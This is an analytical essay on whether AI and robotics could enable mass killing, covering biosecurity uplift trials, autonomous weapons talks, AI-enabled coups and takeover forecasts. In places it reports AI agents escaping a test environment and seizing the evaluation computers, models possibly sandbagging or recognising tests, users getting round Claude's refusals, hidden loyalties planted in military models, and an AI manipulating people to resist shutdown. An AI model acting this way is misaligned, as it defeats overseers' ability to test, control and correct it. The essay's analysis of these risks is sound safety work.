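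Sometimes a model needs very little help to complete a task it has failed. In the RoboColiseum tests, a model recognised a cooking pot but grasped it too awkwardly to lift it. After researchers told the model to hold the handles, it lifted the pot steadily with both hands.

### What does a test of the model alone show?

These gains show why a model's test score is only a lower bound on its capability. Someone who tested Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness at low effort might have concluded that it could seldom learn an unfamiliar game. That conclusion would already have been wrong on the day of the test. Such an error matters more when the ability is dangerous, because a user may later find a harness that the testers did not try.

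Testers can get some idea of how tight the bound is by giving a team a month to improve the harness and recording the best score each week. If the score is still climbing when the month ends, the model can probably do considerably more. If it stopped climbing in the first week even though the team tried several different approaches, it is more likely to be near the model's limit.

Testers also need to ask how much of a gain came from the engineers' work. For each task, Chen and colleagues chose what history Astra would see, what form its instructions could take and which events would prompt a new plan. Someone would have to make these choices again for a new task. A harness that only preserves a model's reasoning should carry over to other tasks more easily.

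Swapping a model's harness doesn't always isolate the harness's effect. Willison (2026) quotes a statement that OpenAI's Codex models "are trained in the presence of the harness", so they learn to use tools and recover from failures with it. Testing such a model with an unfamiliar harness may therefore underestimate its abilities.

Changing the model inside a fixed system can be just as important. *Harness VLA* (2026) left its robot models unchanged and replaced the planner, GPT-5.5, with Astra. On one set of simulated tasks, success rose from 72% to 93%. On another it rose only from 57% to 59%, but that average included two large changes in opposite directions. Success at multi-stage tasks that were new to the robot models rose from 14% to 42.5%, while success at familiar ones fell from 61% to 44%. A company that upgraded the planner could therefore gain an ability it hadn't tested for and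 lose one it relied on.

### When joining makes things worse

Two models together can perform worse than one of them alone. When Galbot's robot had to sort objects by type, Astra scored 100 alone and 71 with π0.5's help. On ten tasks from another benchmark, mostly picking up an object and putting it somewhere, Astra succeeded 98% of the time alone and 92% with π0.5. π0.5 alone succeeded on only 36% of attempts at those tasks, and Galbot suggests that Astra may have spent its effort correcting poor proposals.

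The RoboMME benchmark provides a larger example. In *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026), Astra directly specified where the arm should move and succeeded in 92% of attempts, 13 points more than Chen and colleagues' three-part system. On a peg-insertion task, Astra succeeded in 92% of attempts and the three-part system in 18%. The two systems differ in too many ways to prove that π0.5 was the weakest component of the three-part system, but π0.5 succeeded in only 84% of attempts across the benchmark even with perfect instructions, which supports this explanation.

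So a joined system's performance may not show what its best part can do. An unhelpful part lowers the performance of a particular product but not the underlying capability, because someone else can leave that part out. They have to know which part to leave out, though, and it may differ from task to task, as it did for Galbot.

Speed is a harder problem to fix. Galbot's simulated 30-second run of a walking robot required 250 calls to Astra, which took about 40 seconds each, or nearly three hours in total. The simulation was paused during each call, which would be impossible in a real workshop. Chen and colleagues also paused their simulator. When they let it run, π0.5 usually used all 1,300 of its allowed steps before Astra replied.

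Computing demands are also high, though they can fall quickly, as they did with the bottles. In Galbot's RoboDojo tests, Astra used about 23 million tokens per attempt when it controlled the arms by itself and 12 million when it reviewed π0.5's proposals.

The model can avoid both problems by working out what to do beforehand. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Robot Programs Succeed in 221 of 240 Trials* (2026) describes programs that Claude helped develop for a two-armed robot, which succeeded 92% of the time on eight physical tasks without the model running. This works well when a job is predictable enough to rehearse. In the workshop, the assistant could spend the night working out how to replace a familiar gasket, then do it quickly in the morning. If the wrench slipped in a way the program didn't cover, the robot would need a fast controller that could already handle it, because the language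 model would respond too late.

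## Could such a system help people to kill on a large scale?

A system good enough to guide an apprentice through an unfamiliar repair might also guide a beginner through unfamiliar laboratory work. This is one reason governments and AI developers worry about biological and chemical weapons, which a small group could in principle use to kill thousands of people. Unlike a cyberattack, making such a weapon also requires delicate physical work, which AI is still worst at.

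The known cases all involve people who asked an AI for information or help. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*, there is no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project by itself, obtained materials for one or released a pathogen.

### What has stood in the way

At least six barriers make it hard to kill on this scale with a biological or chemical weapon. The first is intent, since very few people want to do it. Those who do need knowledge of what to make, materials to make it from, and the practical skill to work with them. They also need enough organisation to keep people and money together for months or years without attracting police attention. Finally, they need a way to deliver the weapon to many victims.

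Money and trained staff do not remove these barriers. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had both in the early 1990s and tried biological and chemical weapons. Its biological attacks caused no known deaths, and its nerve agent attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed fewer than twenty people.

Even governments have struggled to produce biological weapons. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* describes how Soviet scientists designed an anthrax weapon at an institute in Russia, then sent detailed protocols and samples to a factory in Kazakhstan. The factory needed five years to produce the weapon. Its staff could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until a team from the institute came to work beside them, and adapting the process to local equipment and conditions took another three years.

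### A trial with 153 beginners

*Uplift* means how much more a person achieves with an AI system than with the other means available. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment on uplift in laboratory biology. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience had access to a well-equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. They were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

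Nobody taught the participants any techniques or told them which supplies to choose. Their tasks were a harmless model of the work needed to make a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main measure was how many participants completed all three core tasks, including keeping a batch of cells alive and growing.

| | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Core tasks, as the researchers assumed beforehand | 40.4% | 18.8% |
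| Core tasks, as experts and superforecasters predicted | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Core tasks, actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Growing cells, actual result | 68.8% | 55.3% |

In the third row, four of 77 people in the first group succeeded and five of 76 in the second, so two more successes in the first group would have reversed the order. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent virologists, but it cannot rule out a smaller effect.

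Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks in the trial and estimated that, on a typical task of this kind, language models multiply the chance of success by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20% of beginners would succeed with the internet alone, an estimated 28% would succeed with a model, with an interval from 15% to 52%. That range includes slight harm, no effect and a large benefit. The researchers had not planned the pooled analysis in advance, which makes it weaker evidence than a planned one.

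The estimate of 1.4 is for one task, not a whole weapons project. The trial left out obtaining the materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants did not have to join the steps into one continuous process. But the group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and it grew cells successfully about six days sooner. Eight weeks may have been too short for an early lead to show up in the number who finished.

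### Bad advice or unskilled hands?

How far the result applies to newer models depends on why the older ones helped so little. One explanation is that the beginners lacked tacit knowledge. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because videos show how a careful person moves their hands. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells than those who used them less.

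The other explanation is that the models were often wrong. Participants got usable instructions for growing cells, but for another core task the models frequently recommended the wrong reagents. Researchers from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the research institute RAND later read the participants' conversations with the models and found frequent incorrect advice, according to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. This suggests that a lack of tacit knowledge was not the only barrier.

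These explanations lead to opposite forecasts. If bad advice was the main obstacle, better models should reduce it even if they can only write text. If beginners mainly lacked practical skill, a model that answered every question perfectly could still help them very little.

The cell-growing task gives some support to the first explanation. Experts had expected it to be hard because it requires sterile technique and judging by eye whether cells are healthy, skills that people usually learn from a mentor. But more than half of the beginners succeeded using only the internet. So at least one skill that experts considered tacit was easier to learn than they had thought.

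Nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial with late-2026 models, so the direct evidence is more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. They expect beginners to get better at using AI, and they did not test models with specialised tools or easier interfaces.

### Expert scores on a screen

Uplift is much larger on computer tasks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, cites a study in which beginners with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as beginners with only the internet, across eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. If that is a ratio of average scores, the internet-only group must have been right less than a quarter of the time, which left plenty of room for improvement.

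The strongest models also do far better than experts on written tests of practical virology. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives OpenAI's latest flagship a score of about 61% on a test where experts score 21.6%. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, scored about three points lower on that test but did better on two other biology tests, and SecureBio found no distinct step change between the models.

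A high score on such a test is weak evidence that a beginner would succeed in a laboratory. Leading models were already outperforming experts on these tests when the 153 participants used the models. Specialists write the test questions in technical language, whereas a beginner may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. The scores are better evidence of what a trained biologist could get from the same model.

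### Where developers draw the line

According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI expected in June 2025 that its coming models would reach its "High" threshold for biology, which covers help to people with a basic technical background. OpenAI later said it was "treating" its GPT-5.6 models as High. It went further with GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, determining that they meet the threshold (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*), but it did not place them at the Critical level for biology.

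Anthropic also has two levels. CB-1 covers help with existing weapons, and CB-2 covers replacing the rare expertise that a well-funded team would need to develop a new one. Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. It judged that the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 gives limited help to people who otherwise lack the ability, but said it was uncertain.

Developers can reasonably announce a high level of danger even though the only large laboratory trial found no significant effect, because they have to consider what they can't rule out when deciding on safeguards. The trial could not rule out a 2.6-fold effect on each task. In 2025, for example, Anthropic deployed Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out significant uplift, according to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025). The thresholds also cover people with more background than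 most of the trial's participants had. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that users with basic university training in biology may benefit more than complete beginners, because they ask better questions and can evaluate the answers.

Evidence about the higher thresholds comes from much smaller exercises. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of one in which two leading experts in pandemic science looked for dangerous new ideas from a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards. They concluded that the model was weak at this and struggled to combine known concepts into anything novel. The experts used short, open-ended prompts to imitate someone without specialist knowledge. The result is therefore reassuring about such a person, but it is much weaker evidence about a team of specialists who spend months on the problem.

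In another exercise, the model had to run several weeks of simulated laboratory work on harmless organisms without human guidance. Of these tests, this one comes closest to testing an integrated system, because the model had to operate instruments, recover from mistakes and interpret the results. But the simulation assumed an advanced, well-resourced facility. OpenAI also says it does not yet know what score should cause concern, so the scores can be used to compare models but not to judge whether a model is dangerous.

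Mowshowitz also worries that models may deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities, which would make all these tests less reliable. He reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when someone was testing it, but he presents no evidence that it deliberately did badly in biology. He thinks the model probably doesn't deserve the Critical rating for biology, but he isn't confident.

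### Which barriers might the missing abilities lower?

Nobody has tested an integrated system against any of the six barriers, so the assessment below is inferred from the separate abilities. It could overestimate or underestimate how much such a system would help an attacker.

**Live video guidance** would mainly affect practical skill. Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* describes laboratory skill as including muscle memory and sense memory, which people acquire from mentors rather than reading. A recorded video can show a beginner the right movement, but an assistant watching through a camera could also point out the beginner's mistakes. In the 2025 trial, 40% of the participants with language models never uploaded an image, so most of this potential benefit went unused.

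Such an assistant would still have to recognise the mistake, which Astra failed to do with Galbot's fallen egg. Many laboratory errors, such as contamination, may not be visible when they happen. Checking each step, as in the 50-step repair, helps much less when a failure is discovered several days later and could have had ten causes.

Of the missing abilities, this one probably requires the least new engineering, because it needs no robot. Researchers could also measure its effect easily by repeating the trial with the same harmless tasks and adding a third group whose assistant can see and speak. If that group did much better than the group with text, we could no longer rely much on attackers' lack of practical skill to stop them.

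**Lasting memory** would mainly affect organisation. A long project depends on knowing what has already failed and why, and much of that knowledge disappears when people leave. An assistant that had followed the work for two years could pass some of that knowledge on to a newcomer. It would also help one person keep track of work that used to require several specialists.

Memory would help most with the part of the problem that someone can record, but the Soviet factory had detailed records and still failed until people came in person. A wrong entry can also mislead a project for a long time, as Claude's note about the building near Mt. Moon did. If the assistant runs on a developer's computers, a long project gives the developer months of conversations in which to notice a pattern that no single question would reveal. The developer has no such chance if the model runs on the user's own computers.

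Robots could in principle replace practical skill altogether. An analysis published by the University of Cambridge suggests that AI could make tacit knowledge less of a barrier as biotechnology becomes more automated and standardised. Robots' poor results with household chores do not rule this out, because a laboratory machine that stays in one place and does a narrow job is more like a factory robot than a humanoid doing laundry.

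Access matters more for laboratory automation than for advice. Automated laboratories are expensive, and most belong to companies or universities with staff who can ask what an experiment is for. So for the next few years, automation would probably help organisations that already have money and premises more than it would help a lone beginner. That could change if general-purpose robots become cheap and get much better hands.

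None of these abilities creates the intent to kill, though a system that makes a plan look feasible might encourage someone who already has that intent. They also do little to help someone obtain controlled materials. Their effect on delivery is harder to assess, but someone who succeeded in a laboratory would still need a way to deliver the weapon.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley writes that people have claimed since the 1980s that each new biological technology would put weapons within reach of the untrained, but that the historical evidence suggests access to technology was never the main obstacle. She objects to treating tacit knowledge as a set of tips that an expert could write down, because some of it belongs to individuals who don't know they have it, and some belongs to teams and disappears when the team breaks up, so no single person can pass it on.

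She also argues that people without a grounding in the subject can't tell good AI advice from bad, which fits the analysis of the trial's transcripts. In her view, even a successful experiment would leave most of the work undone, because the agent would still have to be made into a weapon. Each later stage needs different skills and can ruin the earlier work, so an assessment that covers only the first stage will overestimate the danger.

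Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that this reliance on tacit knowledge creates a false sense of security. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. The case shows that a determined person can sometimes manage difficult practical work without a professional team. But he was working with chemicals, and living material is more sensitive to handling. We also can't tell from a single success how many others tried and failed.

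In an interview with 80,000 Hours, biosecurity researcher Richard Moulange also argues that the barrier is disappearing. He points to AI-designed viruses that infect only bacteria and worked better than the best ones known before. This is strong evidence that AI can contribute to biological design, but weaker evidence about tacit knowledge, because trained scientists made and tested the viruses in a laboratory.

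Much of the disagreement disappears once the user is specified. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument is strongest for a beginner working alone, while Moulange's example concerns professionals. Filippa Lentzos of King's College London says AI amplifies trained researchers' existing expertise rather than removing the need for it, according to Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, which relays a report by The Guardian. Experts consider this amplification the more immediate risk.

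The few public cases fit her description. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. Some users had found ways round Claude's restrictions after it first refused them. This does not prove they were making weapons, because legitimate laboratories do similar research to prepare for pandemics, as Digi24 notes. Separately, Indian police investigated a doctor and others suspected of using chatbots in a plot involving a toxin, but it is unclear whether the chatbots' answers helped them.

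If AI mainly adds to existing expertise rather than training beginners, fewer people are a concern, but each of them already has more of what an attack requires. A trial that finds little uplift among beginners would not detect this risk.

### Why rare successes matter

Sceptics may underestimate the danger even if they are right that nearly every attempt would fail. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ordinary attacks kill 200 people a year and that each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a biological attack that kills a million. About nine centuries in ten would pass without a biological attack, but such attacks would still kill an average of 1,000 people a year, five times as many as ordinary attacks. If AI made them 1.4 times as likely, that average would rise by 400, twice the total from ordinary attacks.

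This reply explains why a small uplift could matter, but it doesn't show that the risk is large. If the chance were 1 in a million instead, the average would be one death a year, and AI would add less than half a death a year. Someone who accepts Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's account of the barriers could reasonably choose the lower number. The factor of 1.4 also comes from harmless laboratory tasks. AI could raise the chance of an attack with many stages by much more than that, or hardly at all.

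Trials cannot show which number is right. Even if none of the 77 people with language models had completed the core tasks, the true success rate could have been almost 4%. An experiment that could detect a chance of 1 in 1,000 would need thousands of participants, and no ethical experiment can include the later stages or recruit people who want to kill. The baseline therefore has to be estimated mostly from the very few attempts in history and from judgement about how closely the future will resemble the past.

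### Screening, detection and vaccines

The harm also depends on what other people do to prevent it. RAND recommends several layers of defence because no single safeguard is enough, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. These layers include restricting access to dangerous capabilities, screening purchases of key materials, detecting misuse, and deterring or responding to attacks. If four layers each independently stopped half of all attempts, about 6% would get through. If two of those layers always failed on the same attempts, 12.5% would.

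AI makes that kind of overlap more likely, because one system might help with both the work and the evasion. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can check orders for dangerous sequences, and Homeland Security Newswire lists new US rules on such orders among recent developments. But Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, sees gaps in DNA screening and in the rules for risky research. SecureBio found that a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards did well on a test of evading screening, though slightly worse than GPT-6 Astra.

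That makes the model's own safeguards important, and they can weaken without anyone intending it. With OpenAI's separate biology filters switched off, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1% of the requests in the same test, whereas earlier models had refused all of them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request. Versions with the full set of safeguards had refused throughout, so the filters worked while the model's own refusals were failing. Neither safeguard is reliable for a model whose weights anyone can download, because a user can run it without the filters and train it to stop refusing.

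Older methods strengthen the physical barriers. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley favours export controls and inspections. Export controls force secret programmes to combine equipment from different sources, which may not fit together. The inspections would take place under the treaty that bans biological weapons, which currently has no system of verification. Inspections can help even when they find nothing. In past cases, including Aum Shinrikyo, the threat of detection may have led programmes to halt their work, move equipment or destroy stocks.

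After an attack, the most useful defence depends on the weapon. A chemical does not spread from person to person, so responders mainly move people away and treat those already exposed. A contagious disease keeps spreading, so early detection is extremely valuable. If cases double every five days, finding the outbreak fifteen days sooner means the response begins with one-eighth as many cases.

Vaccines take longer. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, and the first vaccines to pass large trials were authorised in December. An outbreak that kept doubling every five days would reach everyone in the world in less than six months. Real outbreaks slow down as people avoid each other and become immune, but masks, clean air, tests and isolation would still have to provide most of the protection until a vaccine arrived. AI could shorten that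 wait. The aims of the United Kingdom's new AI Biosecurity Lab, which has £100 million of public money, include developing vaccines and preventing AI-assisted weapons.

These defences are better at preventing the worst outcomes than at keeping an attack below the lower threshold. A vaccine that arrives after six months might save millions of lives, but the first thousand people could die within weeks. Good defences can therefore greatly reduce expected deaths while barely changing the chance of a mass killing.

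## Could machines replace the people whom mass violence has needed?

Killing thousands of people with guns, bombs or machetes has usually taken many perpetrators, though a biological attack might need only a few. The political scientist Scott Straus estimated that 175,000 to 210,000 people took part in the Rwandan genocide of 1994. The genocide killed between 500,000 and 800,000 people in about a hundred days, or roughly two to five for every perpetrator.

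Any of these people might refuse. When Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in August 1991, their coup collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building. *Liberty by Design*, an essay about automated institutions, claims that most soldiers would never fire on civilians even under a direct order.

History does not support so strong a claim. In July 1942 the commander of a German police battalion ordered about 500 men to kill the Jews of Józefów, in Poland, and offered to excuse those who did not feel up to it. About a dozen accepted at once. The historian Christopher Browning estimates that 10% to 20% of the men assigned to shoot eventually avoided doing so, and the rest killed about 1,500 people. In 1989 a Chinese general refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, but other officers led them in. Refusal works when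 the people who refuse are hard to replace or when others join them.

Involving many people also makes a plan hard to hide. If each person who knows of it has an independent 2% chance of exposing it, a plan that needs 200 people has a 1.8% chance of staying secret, and one that needs ten has an 82% chance. Real conspirators' decisions are not independent, since people who work together often keep quiet together, but a smaller group still has fewer people who could leak the plan.

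### Russell's scalable weapons

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that autonomous weapons would make most of these people unnecessary. It takes a million people to fire a million rifles, but a few people could launch a million small armed drones that find their own victims. In his 2021 Reith Lectures for the BBC, he said that a standard shipping container could hold that many. He expects autonomous weapons to become a cheap means of mass destruction that, unlike a nuclear bomb, can target a particular kind of person.

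The militia commander who wants to empty a valley would then no longer need several hundred men willing to do it. Russell's argument also doesn't depend on superhuman intelligence. The drones only have to fly, recognise a person and attack, which is much easier than changing a gasket. But his container example doesn't establish how many of the drones that fit inside would reach anyone.

### How autonomous were military drones in 2026?

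Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) defines autonomous weapons as systems that use sensor data to select and engage targets without human input. Activists say such drones have already struck targets in a few conflict zones but are not widely used, according to *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report published by WFTV. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, mentions concerns about weapons with autonomous features and varying human oversight in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East.

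This is weak evidence about numbers, because the activists are campaigning for a treaty, armies seldom publish how their drones choose targets, and a wrecked drone may not show whether a person chose its target.

Armies have an ordinary military reason to make drones more autonomous. Jamming cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot, so a drone that can finish an attack alone is more likely to hit its target. A government that buys such drones to overcome jamming also gets weapons that can attack without a pilot who might refuse.

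Software can weaken the human check without removing it. Journalists have reported that the Israeli army used two programs, Lavender and The Gospel, to help identify suspected targets in Gaza. Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026) says that these programs help people choose targets and are not autonomous weapons, but warns that operators may end up approving a computer's recommendations automatically. An officer who spent 20 seconds on each name could approve 1,440 in an eight-hour shift. Other people would still have to carry out the attacks, but finding and choosing victims would take far fewer people.

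### The talks in Geneva

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others, but has no rules specifically for autonomous weapons. In September 2026 a group of government experts agreed on elements that such rules could contain. The convention's 128 member states then met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November to decide whether to start negotiating a treaty.

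About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon. Khaama Press reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The convention requires consensus, so a single country can block a decision. Early on 21 November, the members agreed to work on a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to making it binding.

Even a strong treaty might not protect a crowd of protesters from a government's armed robots. The convention covers wars between states and civil wars but excludes riots and other internal disturbances, so the government could argue that the rules did not apply. The treaty might still help indirectly, since a government that never bought such weapons for war would not have them ready to use at home.

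### Coups without an army's consent

Armed robots could also change who can seize power. Today even a dictator needs soldiers to fight and civil servants to govern. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, take over a country, including an established democracy. They consider heads of state, military officials and the leaders of top AI projects the most likely to try.

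The report describes three ways AI could replace that support. A president might have the military's AI systems built to obey him personally, even when his orders are illegal. A developer might train a hidden loyalty into systems that the military buys without knowing about it. Or a few people might keep the most capable AI to themselves, so that those who would normally stop them have only weaker systems.

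Hidden loyalty is especially worrying because models can be copied. A plotter who wants the help of a thousand officers has to approach them one at a time, and any of them may report the plot. If a thousand robots run the same model, they share its loyalties, so the plotter needs to corrupt its training only once. Armies could reduce this risk by buying models from several developers and having separate teams test them, though a plotter at the top of the government might control the tests.

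The argument is about AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. Astra may be close to this level in hacking, but nobody has shown that any system is close in the other two.

Automation could also make refusal more reliable. A developer could train military robots to reject unlawful orders from anyone, and the robots would not go along with a massacre out of fear or loyalty to comrades. But whether an order is lawful depends on facts that a commander can misreport, for instance by claiming that a peaceful crowd is armed. Someone also has to stop the commander from replacing the model with a more obedient one.

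Most coups kill far fewer than 1,000 people, but they matter here because a ruler who no longer depends on soldiers and officials has less reason to fear their reaction to a later massacre. That ruler depends on the machines instead. A reader who commented on *AI-enabled coups* points out that the plotters would have to trust their AI and could not easily use people to control it. If the AI had goals of its own, the coup would have made it easier for the AI to take power itself.

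### Christiano's forecast of an AI takeover

Paul Christiano discussed this possibility in the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. He helped invent a standard method of training chatbots from human feedback, was the US government's head of AI safety until that year, and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he was speaking for himself. In the text published by Christiano and Wiblin, he defines a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals and deciding what happens on Earth, with anyone trying to stop them as powerless as one person against the US military. He sees a "high risk" of such a takeover within three years.

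His numbers are easy to misquote because they depend on different conditions. The September estimates come from Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), and the two November estimates for the next year come from Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026). *Superintelligence* here means AI that is much better than people at almost everything.

| What he is estimating | Condition | Chance |
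|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic loss of control within a year (September) | – | 4% |
| Catastrophic loss of control within three years (September) | – | 15% |
| Takeover within a year (November) | Allows for some precautions | Closer to 10% than to 1% |
| Superintelligence within a year (November) | Developers do not slow down | About 1 in 3 |
| Takeover, no date given (November) | Developers build AI in the fastest and easiest way | About 1 in 2 |

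The "coin flip" in the last row is therefore not his overall forecast, and he hopes the real probability is much lower. Each figure is a personal judgement, because he says there is no quantitative model or comparable set of past events to base them on. His probability of mass death is lower than his probability of takeover, because he thinks it "reasonably likely", but not certain, that many people would die during or soon after a takeover.

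His one-year estimate roughly doubled in two months, if "catastrophic loss of control" and "takeover" mean about the same thing. One reason was progress in mathematics, where he thinks AI achieved more in October than the field had in the previous decade. He fears that the same could happen in AI research, with each improvement speeding up the next. He also cites a set of freelance jobs that take about ten hours each. A year ago, AI systems completed less than 2% of them acceptably, and now they complete around 40%. These are good reasons to expect faster progress on computer tasks, but they are much weaker evidence about whether an AI system would try to overthrow a government, or succeed.

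According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), Christiano expects increasingly powerful AI systems to have several abilities that could help them succeed: carrying out cyberattacks, manipulating people, creating new weapons and taking control of robots. He also thinks that in four years the world could have billions of AI systems that outperform the best people at everything. In an older interview, Patel's *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, the researcher Carl Shulman gives a similar list and adds that AI systems could offer technology to countries that cooperate with them.

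An AI system that can recruit people through manipulation may not have to replace them. In Gibbs (2026), *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, Christiano describes a system that finds human allies and sets people with conflicting aims against each other. If a government then tried to shut it down, ordinary people might not know whether the AI had gone wrong or the government was abusing its power. People can refuse to take part in mass violence only if they know what they are taking part in, and a soldier who would never take orders from a machine might obey them if they seemed to come from a general.

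In the July 2026 Hugging Face incident, a large group of AI agents that OpenAI was testing coordinated to escape their closed environment and ended up controlling the computers running their evaluation. Christiano and Wiblin think events unfolded almost as they would in an attempted takeover, except that the agents did not see humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely.

A central disagreement is whether a more capable group would go further. Zvi (2026), *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, finds the danger credible but lists several ways such an incident could end well. The AI might stop once it got the score it was seeking, it might judge that going further was too risky, or people might notice in time. Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, rejects the idea of human extinction by AI. In Mounk's *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*,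 he calls it a "made-up risk" that comes mainly from science fiction and compares it to an alien landing, though he considers biological warfare a real danger. The comparison is weak because AI systems, unlike aliens, have been observed breaking out of a laboratory. But Kaplan can reasonably ask for evidence that AI could get from cheating on a test to defeating an army, and so far there is little.

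### Factories, batteries and spare parts

Supplying a machine army is no longer a serious obstacle for a state at war. Ukraine, for example, planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones in 2025. At that rate, buying Russell's million would take about twelve weeks. But those purchases depend on a whole country's factories, workers and imported parts, which a small group would not have. Such a group would have to steal drones, take over a government's stock or buy them in quantities that are hard to hide.

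The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence research group, estimated in early 2025 that 60% to 80% of Ukraine's small attack drones failed to reach their targets. Jamming was one cause, and soldiers also use nets, guns and other drones to stop them. The failure rate could be lower in a massacre, because villagers have no jammers. Even if 99% of a million drones failed, 10,000 would reach their targets.

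Small drones usually fly for less than an hour, so people have to drive them close to the victims in trucks and recharge them. People also have to replace broken parts, because robots that can't load a dishwasher probably can't repair a drone. These people could refuse too, but they are further from the killing than a soldier with a rifle, and someone who makes batteries may never learn that they were used in the drones.

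A robot force's need for supplies protects people much better against permanent rule by machines than against a sudden attack. A force that loses 2% of its machines a day, with no replacements, is down to half its size after about five weeks and to 16% after three months. That is long enough for a massacre or a coup, which may be over in days, but too short to control a hostile country for years.

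An AI system acting by itself would also be limited, because it needs electricity, cooling and new chips, all of which depend on human workers until robots can do their jobs. If it killed most people before then, it would soon lose these supplies. It could take over existing machines, but most of the world's five million industrial robots are bolted to factory floors, and it could use armed drones only if it got into the systems that control them.

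Christiano's scenario avoids part of this problem, because people might keep the power stations running if the AI system paid, deceived or threatened them. According to Patel's summary, he also thinks that a system trained entirely inside a data centre could still have abilities that leave people little chance of controlling it. That claim is more convincing for hacking and persuasion, which happen largely on computers, than for physical work, at which robots are still slow and unreliable. A takeover that relies on human workers could come sooner than one that doesn't, but those workers would be able to stop it.

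### Could a cyberattack kill many people without any robots?

An attacker who cut off electricity, water or hospital services for long enough would kill some people. In February 2021 a winter storm left more than 4.5 million homes in Texas without power, many of them for days. The state attributed 246 deaths to the storm, and outside estimates are higher. The power cuts did not cause all of these deaths, but a longer failure over a larger area in equally cold weather could plausibly kill more than 1,000 people.

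Known cyberattacks have done far less harm. In December 2015 hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and workers restored it within hours, partly by operating switches by hand. After a 2024 attack on a company that ran blood tests for London hospitals, one hospital trust found that the resulting delay had contributed to a patient's death. An attacker who wants to kill thousands has to keep essential services down for days or weeks while skilled people try to restore them.

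The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested how well AI models can carry out the technical part of such an attack. In March 2026 it published results from two simulations, one of a company's office network and the other of an industrial control system, the kind of equipment that runs a power station. The best single run on the office network completed 22 of 32 steps, work that would take a human expert about six hours. On the industrial system, the newest models completed an average of 1.2 to 1.4 of seven steps.

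This result suggests that breaking into an electricity company's office computers is easier for AI than controlling its equipment. The result is already dated, because the newest models tested came out in February 2026, about seven months before OpenAI released Astra, which the company judged to have crossed its Critical threshold for hacking. The institute also found that performance kept improving when a model had more computing for each attempt, so the March scores are not an upper limit. However, the simulations had no active defenders, and completing one would show that a model can disrupt equipment, not that it can keep the power off.

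AI could make a difference mainly by attacking many places at once. A skilled human team can work on only a few targets, whereas copies of one model could try a hundred electricity companies on the same night. If each attempt had a 5% chance of success, about five companies would lose power, and they would compete for the same repair crews and spare parts. If all hundred used the same faulty software, far more could lose power at once.

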